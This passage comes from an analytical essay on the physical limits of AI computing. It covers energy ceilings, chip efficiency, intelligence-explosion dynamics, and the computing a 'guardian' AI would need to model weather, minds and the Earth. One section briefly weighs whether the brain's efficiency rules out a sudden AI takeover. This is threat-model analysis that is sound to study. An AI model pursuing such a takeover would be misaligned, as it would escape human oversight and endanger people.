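The totals also depend on the starting point, which assumes that all data centres run AI chips at full speed. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts AI's share of data centres at 10–20%, which would add 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude to every total. Accepting 12 °C of warming instead of 1.8 °C would add another 0.8 orders of magnitude to the totals for the Earth. A fair summary is that today's AI is eight orders of magnitude, give or take two, below the ceiling for irreversible computers on a habitable Earth.

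### What fivefold growth would imply

If AI's computing grew fivefold every year, it would take log F / log 5 years to grow by a factor F, so eight orders of magnitude would take about 11 years. That rate is faster than the record for a single site, which grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months. A tenfold error in the ceiling would move the date of reaching it by only 17 months.

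This doesn't mean computing will reach the ceiling in the late 2030s. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it grows about 1.3-fold a year, so power would have to grow 3.9-fold a year to supply the rest of the growth in computing. At that rate, in a little over four years data centres would be using as much energy as all of humanity does now. In a little over seven years they would use up the heat budget, and chips would by then be only about seven times as efficient as today's.

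Power use is actually growing much more slowly. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, and Nachtrieb and Smith assume 15% annual growth for AI. The largest training runs can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. Fivefold growth must therefore slow down well before eight orders of magnitude, and the calculation doesn't show where computing will level off.

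### The limits of silicon chips

Chips made with today's technology have a lower ceiling than the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy per FLOP as the sum of two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches, C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average wire length, and V the voltage. The formula assumes one charged wire per switch.

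A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch in each operation, so N, the number of transistors that switch per operation, is at least 30. Control circuits and other overheads raise it to as much as 3,000. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to perhaps 0.1, and smaller transistors would allow shorter wires. The wires' capacitance per metre is harder to reduce, since it barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

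Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach this ceiling around 2043. A ceiling one standard deviation higher or lower would move that date by about six years.

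The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips become much cheaper, electricity will make up most of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need at least $2 billion of electricity on H100s, but about $10 million at the CMOS ceiling.

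### Forethought's estimates

In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought published a rough note on how far AI could improve in three ways. The note measures all three in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology, present kind of chip | about 2 |
| Chip technology, near the Landauer limit | about 6 |
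| Chip production, energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, all the Sun's energy | about 14 |

Adding them up gives about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the Sun.

The software estimate assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought extrapolated from earlier models and expected GPT-6's training to take 10²⁹ FLOP, which suggests that AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. The estimate then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. For example, people spend little of their time on focused study, and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

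This is the weakest of the three estimates. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP implies the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 30 years. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) uses an estimate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 10²⁹ and remove the first five orders of magnitude. The other four to ten come from a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be.

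Physics hardly limits how much software can improve. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* measures learning by the bits of structure that a system retains per joule, and derives a ceiling of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin for a system that reuses its memory. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of Gemini Ultra's, would use at least 3.6 × 10¹³ joules on H100s. If the model stored a trillion 16-bit numbers, it could retain at most 0.4 bits per joule, which is 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. No known learning method comes close to the ceiling, so the gap isn't a forecast of progress, but it leaves plenty of room for Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude.

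Forethought's estimate for chips is too high. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit FLOP erases about 10 bits, only slightly more than the minimum possible. By the square rule used for multipliers, it erases about 150 bits. This lowers the headroom from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 5.3, and using reliable switches would lower it by another two.

The estimate for chip production on Earth multiplies AI's share of electricity by 100 and the world's energy capture by 3,000. If AI starts with 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, it would end up with roughly 1 to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, close to the heat budget of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. But if "energy capture" means all the energy humanity uses, 3,000 times as much is a third of the sunlight the Earth intercepts, which is more than solar panels with 20% efficiency could supply even if they covered the whole planet.

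Forethought says it is less confident in this note than in its usual work. It deliberately left human constraints out of the note, and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

### Other kinds of ceiling

In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, listed six kinds of ceiling that could stop AI from improving itself:

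- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The best possible algorithms and hardware would still have limited energy. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a long time.
- **Hardware.** The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
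- **Algorithms.** The best neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program on the same hardware.
- **Training data.** Available data leaves out much of what people know, especially things that are hard to put into words.
- **Earlier limits.** Flaws in the AI that starts the process could make it stall before it reaches any of the others.

The headroom calculation covers only energy and hardware. An AI limited by its algorithms or data could stop improving with most of the eight orders of magnitude of headroom unused.

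Ord also looks at how quickly an AI could approach a ceiling. Each improvement takes time to design, build and put to use before it can help with the next one, and he calls this the generation time. In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

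A minimum doubling time prevents this. Eight orders of magnitude is about 27 doublings, which would take just under four years in Solomonoff's model. They would take 5.7 years if each doubling took at least a month, and 15.5 years if each took at least six months. Growth is still very fast in both cases, but it becomes exponential once the doubling time stops shrinking.

Each cycle of improvement seems very likely to take some minimum time. Ord's examples range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest cycles improve only a small part of an AI system, so he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else changes. Further gains in chip efficiency depend on some of the slowest cycles, so an AI may use up the quick gains in software long before it gets far with hardware.

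*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) converts a site's power, cooling and memory bandwidth into a maximum rate of improvement, and derives conditions under which such limits rule out infinite growth in a finite time. This is useful for checking a mathematical model but offers little reassurance in practice, because ruling out infinite growth still allows a rise of eight orders of magnitude.

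### Does energy use rule out superintelligence?

In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses, and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that at the average efficiency of computers then in use, 10 terawatts corresponded to 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, that rate takes about 400 megawatts, less than half the power of the largest AI site of 2026.

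Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make a more detailed case. They multiply four numbers:

power = (power of one brain) × (brain's efficiency advantage) × (number of brains to beat) × (margin of superiority)

The estimate assumes that a human brain runs on 12 watts. The brain's efficiency advantage over computers is calculated from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its computer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Scaling up to a human brain and correcting for the slow speed gives an advantage of 2.7 × 10¹³. The estimate also assumes that a superintelligence must beat all eight billion humans combined by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. That would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts,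 or 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts to beat one person by the same factor.

Even these figures don't exceed the physical ceilings. The larger one is 2% of the Sun's output, and the smaller one fits within the Earth's heat budget. The preprint was titled *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, but the published paper says superintelligence is possible in principle, though unlikely in the foreseeable future with current kinds of computer.

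The figures are also too high. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives an advantage of 2.3 × 10⁸ before the correction for speed, not the published 9 × 10⁸. The Blue Brain computer also performed only about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. Frontier, a supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan mention in the same paper, was already about 15 times as efficient. Their simulation figures imply that beating one person takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Chips with 2026 efficiency would need 1.3 × 10¹² watts for that, about the generating capacity of the United States. Chips at the CMOS ceiling would need 4.5 gigawatts at 16 bits, or about 70 gigawatts if the simulation needs 64 bits.

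The main problem is Stiefel and Coggan's assumption that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of one, even though it needn't copy the brain's structure. Sandberg's counterexample is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain uses billions of neurons, but almost none of their activity is necessary for sorting.

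Language models show that the same can be true of harder tasks. A model with 300 billion parameters performs roughly 600 billion FLOP to write each token (a word or part of a word). On an H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, writing ten tokens a second would take about 43 watts, around twice the power of a brain. This excludes cooling and training. Training Gemini Ultra on H100s would use at least as much energy as 3,000 human brains use in their first 20 years, although one training run serves every copy of a model.

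Stiefel and Coggan don't accept success in limited areas, such as writing, as evidence of human-level intelligence. A model that writes well may indeed lack other abilities, but nobody has shown that adding them would multiply the energy required by billions.

Hardware requirements could make AI impractical long before it reaches the limits set by physics. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a future in which AI runs the world through remotely controlled robots, and says this would be unworkable if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips. If those chips were H100s, each robot would need about 7 megawatts of power.

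### How close the brain is to its own limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so energy limits can't rule out human-level intelligence. It's less clear whether a machine could be much more efficient than a brain, and Sandberg shows that the answer depends on what counts as computing.

At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly twice the value Sandberg uses. The brain's 20 watts is then enough for 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or about 8 million for each synapse, the connection between two neurons. The standard detailed model of a neuron's electrical activity takes 1.2 million FLOP per second for each part it simulates. If every synapse does the equivalent of that much work, the brain is extremely efficient, because it has enough energy for only about seven erasures per FLOP, while a digital circuit needs about 600 at 16-bit precision.

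But a simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces much of the same behaviour with about a hundredth of the arithmetic. In another simplified model, a network of neurons loses only about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons firing about once a second, erasing that information takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain uses almost 11 orders of magnitude more than that.

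Measuring the energy of a single event avoids some of this disagreement. Sandberg cites an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ joules for passing a signal across one synapse, which is over three million times the Landauer limit. An H100 uses about 70 times as much for one 16-bit FLOP. The brain is therefore 70 times as efficient as the chip if a synaptic signal is equivalent to one FLOP, and 7,000 times as efficient if it is equivalent to a hundred. Synaptic signaling is far from the limit in either case, though a signal may do more computing than a simple count suggests.

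How close the brain's efficiency is to the physical limit matters in arguments about how suddenly AI could overtake humanity. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, part of a long online debate about the brain's efficiency, criticises the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. If brains are close to the best that physics allows, an AI can't make that jump by quickly inventing far more efficient hardware.

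Even if AI never became more efficient than the brain, it could still reach superintelligence by using more power. All eight billion human brains together use about 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, only three times as much as the world's data centres. At the brain's efficiency, the Earth's heat budget would allow for 6 × 10¹³ brains, or 7,500 for every person alive. The efficiency limit might still be an obstacle to a sudden takeover.

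### The cost of moving data

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, bases his scepticism on chips rather than brains. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that most people who expect superintelligence forget that computing is physical. A chip has to bring data together before it can do arithmetic on it, and shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic faster than that of moving data.

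The energy figures that Ho and colleagues collect support this. A 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching two 16-bit numbers therefore takes about a thousand times as much energy as multiplying them, so a chip has to reuse each number many times. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites a study which found a similar imbalance in the human cortex, where communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation.

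Dettmers thinks graphics processors stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. Since then, he says, most gains have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

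Dettmers is probably right that lower precision can't add much more efficiency, since there is little room below 4 bits. But the CMOS ceiling is 207 times the efficiency of an H100 after allowing for precision, so even ordinary chips have a lot of room to improve. That figure is optimistic about the problem Dettmers describes, because Ho and colleagues mainly count the short wires inside the arithmetic units and leave out the longer connections to memory. Much of the remaining improvement will be out of reach unless engineers also reduce the energy used to move data.

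Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that sells AI computing, published a reply the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers greatly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together will bring the next tenfold improvement. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where he debated Dettmers, Fu added that today's models don't yet reflect the newest hardware. Fu's employer would benefit if he were right, but his claim is compatible with Dettmers's point about memory, because a chip waiting for data is underused. Dettmers's two-year prediction runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge.

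He argues more broadly that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply much of that growth, and he thinks developers will now have to buy more hardware instead. The physical ceilings stay the same, but the headroom below them allows less progress. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing, eight orders of magnitude allow only eight steps.

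## How much computing it takes to model the world

Whether eight orders of magnitude of headroom is a lot depends on the task. A system that protected humanity would need to model the things that could hurt people. Predicting asteroid paths takes almost no computing, while modeling weather or human society takes far more. Simulating the Earth exactly, down to its physics, would take more computing than any star could power.

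### Asteroid orbits

A program predicts an asteroid's orbit in small time steps, starting from the asteroid's position and velocity. At each step, it adds up the gravitational pull of the Sun, the planets and a few other large bodies, then calculates the asteroid's new position and velocity. With steps of one day, a century takes about 36,500 steps. At a generous 10⁴ FLOP per step, that is about 3.7 × 10⁸ FLOP per asteroid.

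The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2026* lists 40,792 known near-Earth asteroids. Computing the paths of all of them for a century would take 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about two and a half minutes on a laptop that performs 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

ESA also keeps a risk list of 1,905 asteroids that have some chance of hitting the Earth. Telescopes can't measure an orbit exactly, so one way to estimate the chance is to simulate many copies of an asteroid from slightly different starting points and count how many hit. Simulating a million copies of each asteroid on the list would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that has reached 4.35 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in a standard 64-bit test, could do this in about two seconds.

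The hard part is finding the asteroids. NASA counts 11,373 known near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres and estimates that another 14,000 remain to be found, so about 45% are known. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the figure at about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Astronomers have found 874 of the asteroids over a kilometre wide, which could do global damage, and about 50 are left. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* puts the share found at about 30% for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres.

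Astronomers found 263 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes in January 2026. If about 29% of them were wider than 140 metres, the same share as among those already known, finding the remaining 14,000 of that size at that rate would take 15 years. It would probably take longer, because the easiest ones to see tend to be found first. A faster computer could help pick faint moving dots out of telescope images, but only after a telescope has collected the light.

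### The atmosphere at one kilometre

A weather model divides the air into cells and repeatedly calculates how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring cells. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number. It also requires halving the time step, because the calculation goes wrong if air moves much more than one cell per step. The model therefore needs eight times as much computing, or sixteen times as much if the layers of cells are also half as thick.

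*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of ICON, a global model with cells 1.25 kilometres wide. Besides the atmosphere, the model includes the oceans, sea ice, plants and the flow of carbon between them. The atmosphere alone has about 3 × 10¹⁰ cells in 90 layers, and the model updates them every 10 simulated seconds. On 20,480 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER, it ran at 145.7 simulated days per real day, in a test that covered only three simulated hours.

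This was the fastest of the four models compared. SCREAM, an American model, had simulated 458 days per day of computing on most of the supercomputer Frontier, but with cells 3.25 kilometres wide. The eightfold rule implies that it would simulate only 26 days per day with cells 1.25 kilometres wide.

Running ICON on ten times as many chips, 20,480 instead of 2,048, made it only 4.5 times as fast. The model also does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so memory limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Dettmers describes the same problem for AI.

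### The atmosphere at one millimetre

ICON can represent thunderstorms directly, but a gust between two buildings is much smaller than its cells. Like other weather models, it uses approximate rules for whatever its cells are too large to show. Calculating all the motion of the air directly would take cells as small as the smallest swirls. Large swirls break up into smaller ones until the air's own stickiness, its viscosity, smooths them out. This happens at a size of roughly:

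η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

Here ν is the viscosity of air divided by its density, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, and ε is the power that turbulence turns into heat in each kilogram of air. For moderately turbulent air, with ε at 10⁻³ watts per kilogram, η is 1.4 millimetres. A grid of about one millimetre is therefore a reasonable choice. The computing needed follows in five steps:

1. The atmosphere would be about 8 kilometres deep if all of it were as dense as it is at sea level. Filling that depth over the whole Earth takes 4 × 10²⁷ cells of one cubic millimetre.
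2. A wind of 10 metres per second crosses a millimetre in 10⁻⁴ seconds, so the model needs 10⁴ steps per second.
3. Updating the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture in one cell takes perhaps 10³ FLOP.
4. Keeping pace with real weather therefore takes 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP/s.
5. At 10⁴ bit erasures per 64-bit FLOP, the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin gives a minimum power of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ watts.

That is about seven times all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and nearly 1,000 times the heat budget of 1% of absorbed sunlight. The table changes one assumption at a time:

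| Change to the estimate | FLOP/s | Power at the Landauer limit (W) | Multiple of the sunlight reaching the Earth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 4 × 10³⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 7 |
| Cells one centimetre wide | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0007 |
| 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10³⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.4 |
| 10⁴ FLOP per cell per step | 4 × 10³⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 70 |
| Ten days of weather per day | 4 × 10³⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 70 |
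| Steps short enough to follow sound waves | 1.4 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 230 |
| Switches that dissipate 100 times the Landauer limit | 4 × 10³⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 700 |

The width of the cells matters most, because the computation required grows with the fourth power of the resolution. The baseline is probably too high, since much of the atmosphere is calm. By the formula for η, air with a hundredth of the turbulence can be modeled with cells about three times as wide, which cuts the computation to a hundredth. On the other hand, a model must run faster than the weather to forecast it, which increases the power required. All these power figures assume irreversible logic.

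Real computers are much further from being able to run the millimetre model. JUPITER's chips updated about 30,000 atmospheric cells per joule, assuming they drew their full rated power. At that efficiency, the model would need 1.3 × 10²⁷ watts, more than three times the output of the Sun.

Memory would be less of a problem. ICON stores about 12 numbers per atmospheric cell. At 64 bits per number, the millimetre grid would need about 3 × 10³⁰ bits. Drexler's design for solid memory, at ten atoms per bit, would hold that in about 600 tonnes. The same data would fill the memory of about five billion billion H100s.

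### Eight billion minds

Many of the dangers a guardian would have to foresee, such as wars and bank runs, depend on what people do. One way to estimate the computing needed to foresee them is to calculate how much it would take to run a model of every person's brain.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what one human brain does, given the right software. He mainly counts the signals that cross synapses. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

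Another method, scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, suggests 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this estimate less, partly because those networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires. He puts the chance that doing what the brain does takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

Running eight billion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or 8,000 times the peak of the largest AI site of 2026. With chips of 2026 efficiency, this would use 8 × 10¹² watts, about 40% of humanity's total energy use. Chips at the CMOS efficiency ceiling would need about half the power that the world's data centres used in 2025. Physics allows this, and CMOS chips would exceed the Earth's heat budget, by a factor of about 23, only at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10²¹ FLOP/s per mind.

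Modelling all those minds would take only one five-billionth of the computing needed to model the atmosphere at millimetre resolution. This is because Carlsmith's estimate leaves out nearly everything inside a neuron that doesn't affect the signals it sends, while the atmosphere estimate includes every swirl of air, whether or not it matters.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates that all human thought so far has taken 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, assuming each brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ per second. According to PBS's *Are we living in someone else's fantasy?*, he also assumes that about 100 billion people have ever lived. Together, these figures imply an average life of only three years. With 30 years, the range becomes 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. Bostrom says an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't matter much to his argument, and it doesn't matter much here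 either. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the total is about 10³⁵ FLOP. The largest AI site of 2026 would need three million years for that, but CMOS chips at their ceiling could do it in about three days within the Earth's heat budget.

### Why running minds is not the same as knowing them

Simulating the world's eight billion people accurately would require knowing what is in their minds, as well as having enough computing power to run them. For example, whether a bank fails on Monday may depend on what its customers heard over the weekend, how much they owe and whose advice they trust. Without those details, a simulation of generic minds could produce a believable bank run, but it couldn't be used to predict whether a particular bank will have one.

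Reading the contents of people's brains directly would require measuring at least 10¹⁴ synapses per person. Carlsmith points out that neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how even one neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

Watching people from the outside reveals much less. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* quotes an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that information passes through a human being at about 10 bits per second. If a person's behavior carries information at about that rate, 30 years of complete observation would yield about 10¹⁰ bits, or at most one bit for every 10,000 synapses. This doesn't make people unpredictable, because a useful prediction may need only a small part of what is in someone's head. But more FLOP/s can't replace the missing information, which has to come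 from observation.

Carlsmith says that even with a computer that could run a system as capable as a brain, creating or training that system is a substantial further challenge.

### A complete physical copy of the Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks whether our world could be a computer simulation, and calculates what it would take to simulate the Earth in full. Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, starts from the Bekenstein bound. For a sphere with the Earth's radius and mass-energy, the bound is 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits. He then charges the Landauer limit for each bit at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation:

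9.8 × 10⁷⁴ × kT ln 2 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁵² joules

This is roughly half the mass-energy of a typical globular cluster, a ball of several hundred thousand stars. That energy would only load the data, and Vazza expects each time step to need about the same amount. By his figures, the simulation would use up the Milky Way's entire mass-energy in fewer than ten million steps.

Vazza also tries a coarser version, which only has to agree with what people can observe. Neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, cross the Earth with energies of up to 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. He takes this wavelength as the coarsest resolution allowed. The number of bits drops to 1.65 × 10⁵¹, and the energy needed to load them drops to 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules, which is what the Sun emits in about two minutes.

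Running the coarse version is much harder than loading it. Light crosses that wavelength in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Even on a black hole, the fastest physically possible computer Vazza identifies, one simulated second would take between 1 million and 100 million years. He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his numbers imply 1.3 million. He estimates that running the simulation in real time would take at least 10⁶⁶ watts.

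Vazza grants that a system may need fewer bits than the Bekenstein bound allows, but thinks it implausible that the true number is several orders of magnitude lower. That seems wrong for the Earth, which has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. At ten bits per atom, a reasonable value for warm rock and metal, it contains about 10⁵¹ bits, roughly 24 orders of magnitude below his figure.

His conclusion still holds after the correction, at least for an exact copy run on irreversible logic. Simulations that follow individual atoms typically use steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating 10⁵⁰ atoms in real time would take 10⁶⁵ updates per second. If each update erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the copy would use 3 × 10⁴⁴ watts, nearly a billion billion times the output of the Sun. No superintelligence limited to one star could run such a model in real time this way.

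### Convincing models and correct ones

Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) replied to Vazza's paper with a commentary in the same journal, and they set out their argument in a newsletter post in Simulism. They say that Vazza refuted the idea of a simulation that computes all of physics everywhere, and that nobody serious had proposed one. They argue that a simulator would only have to give the people inside a consistent experience, much as a video game draws the walls a player can see without modelling the molecules in them.

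Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2003. He wrote that a simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and could wait until somebody looked through an electron microscope to fill in what it shows. He made an exception for computers, because people rely on their hidden workings and can check the results. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says that the critique in Vazza's paper misses the point. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, a preprint, proposes computing events only as observers encounter them.

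Vazza had already addressed this objection in the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He argues that if many people share one world, keeping their experiences consistent requires a model of that world, and that once they do physics experiments, the model soon needs as much computing as his coarse Earth. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without arguing for it. They have a point, because a handful of energetic neutrinos doesn't require that resolution throughout the planet at every moment. After the commentary came out, Vazza (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

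Filling in details on demand helps a guardian less than it helps a simulator. A simulator can invent any detail that looks right, and Bostrom adds that it could edit people's memories or rerun the last few seconds if they noticed a mistake. A guardian has to predict what will really happen. If it needs to determine whether a virus in a particular city has acquired a dangerous mutation, inventing a plausible virus doesn't help. It can skip details that don't affect the outcome, but it has to get the others right.

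### What a useful model can leave out

An asteroid 140 metres wide contains roughly 10³⁵ atoms, and an orbit program represents it with six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A life insurer needs little more than the ages of a million customers to predict fairly well how many will die next year. Neither model would improve much with a millionfold increase in detail.

Learned weather models can save a lot of computing by forecasting without solving the equations of moving air. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, then feeds its predictions back in to extend the forecast to ten days. Its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator.

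In DeepMind's tests, GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, while the physics-based forecast can take hours on a supercomputer. The European centre has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and says the learned model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics-based one.

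That chip can do at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a minute, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each second of weather forecast. The millimetre model would use 24 orders of magnitude more. It would also show details that GraphCast can't, such as the gusts in a single street, but few people planning for a storm next week need those.

The savings depend on earlier work. GraphCast learned from weather records in which a physics-based model had filled the gaps between observations, and it needs a similar reconstruction of today's weather to start from. Learned models may also be less reliable for events unlike anything in their training data, and those are the events a guardian would most need to foresee. For example, nobody has decades of climate records from after a nuclear war, so researchers would have to add the smoke from burning cities to a physics-based model to study it. At ICON's speed on JUPITER,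 simulating ten years of climate would take 25 days and about 8 gigawatt-hours for the chips, an amount of energy the largest AI site of 2026 can use in eight hours.

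## Where more computing stops helping

A computer built from reliable irreversible switches and powered by the Sun's whole output would have about 10²⁰ times the computing power of the world's data centres in 2025. It could test 10²⁰ times as many candidate drugs. But it would forecast a chaotic system only a little further ahead, and it couldn't work out a fact that nobody has measured.

### How errors grow

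In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at δ reaches δe^(t/τ) after a time t, where τ is the Lyapunov time. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after:

t = τ ln(Δ/δ)

Starting data 10²⁰ times finer would extend the forecast by τ × ln(10²⁰), or about 46 Lyapunov times. More computing alone would add less, because finer data has to come from better instruments. A weather model with 10²⁰ times the computing could make its cells only 10⁵ times narrower, since the computing required grows with the fourth power of the resolution. By the same formula, that would add about 11.5 Lyapunov times.

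How much this matters depends on the system. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) gives the solar system's Lyapunov time as about 5 million years, so 46 Lyapunov times would be about 230 million years.

Pinball becomes unpredictable much sooner. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), an essay for the AI research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger considers a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres. If the ball hits a disk of radius R a distance d off target, the surface there is tilted by at least d/R from the surface at the target point. The ball therefore leaves at an angle that is wrong by at least 2d/R. After crossing a gap of length L, it is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d for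 these disks. At this rate, an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss the next disk.

Heninger says quantum mechanics rules out anything finer than atomic precision. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle allows errors about ten million times smaller than that. But the extra precision hardly affects his conclusion, because it extends the forecast only from 12 bounces to about 22.

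### Three black holes

More computing can reduce rounding errors, which grow in the same way as errors in the data. Boekholt and colleagues tested how much this helps. They simulated 1,212 trios of equal masses falling together from rest, usually until one body escaped, and then ran each simulation backwards. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate run should return to its starting point.

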